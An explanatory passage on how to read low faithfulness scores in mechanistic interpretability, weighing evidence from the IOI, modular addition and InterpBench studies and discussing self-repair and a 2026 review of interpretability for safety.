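Researchers disagree about what low scores mean for the field. Sceptics take them as a sign that the explanations are poor, as with the causal scrubbing results for IOI that Buck Shlegeris called mediocre. They want methods tested on practical tasks, against what people can achieve without the explanation. The IOI study does not do well on this test, because people could think of repeating the indirect object without knowing the circuit.

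Defenders can point to small models in which explanations held up. Redwood Research describes a study in which Nanda and Lieberum had concluded that a network relies on a few key frequencies to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Setting these frequencies to zero greatly increased the loss, while setting random other frequencies to zero had no effect. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested ten InterpBench models, and their known circuits agreed with the full models on 97% to 100% of held-out answers.

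These cases show that a correct circuit can score close to 100% even when researchers ablate everything else, which is evidence against blaming every low score on ablation. They are weaker evidence that researchers can explain large language models, because the modular addition network performs a single task and InterpBench's developers built its circuits into the models.

Another defence is that many uses don't require a complete account. Rushing and Nanda argue that finding a circuit only requires separating important components from unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect. But Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that borderline components may be misclassified, and that self-repair sometimes hides a component's effect entirely. Hanna and Mueller's work on ambiguous sentences also supports this defence,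 since changing a few features reversed Pythia's preferred reading even though the circuit's faithfulness was far from 1.

How much the unexplained remainder matters depends on the claim. Evidence that a model uses a certain feature can be convincing even if most of the model remains unexplained. But a claim that the model has no other way to produce a behaviour, or that it never behaves differently on rare inputs, is about the remainder. A high faithfulness percentage offers little support for such a claim, because self-repair, cancellation and averaging can make the remainder look smaller than it is.

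*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the 2026 review, leaves the dispute open. It treats pursuing complete mechanistic understanding and using partial understanding for specific safety tasks as separate research programmes with different goals and trade-offs. According to the review, it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the most serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. It also lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on interpretability for safety.
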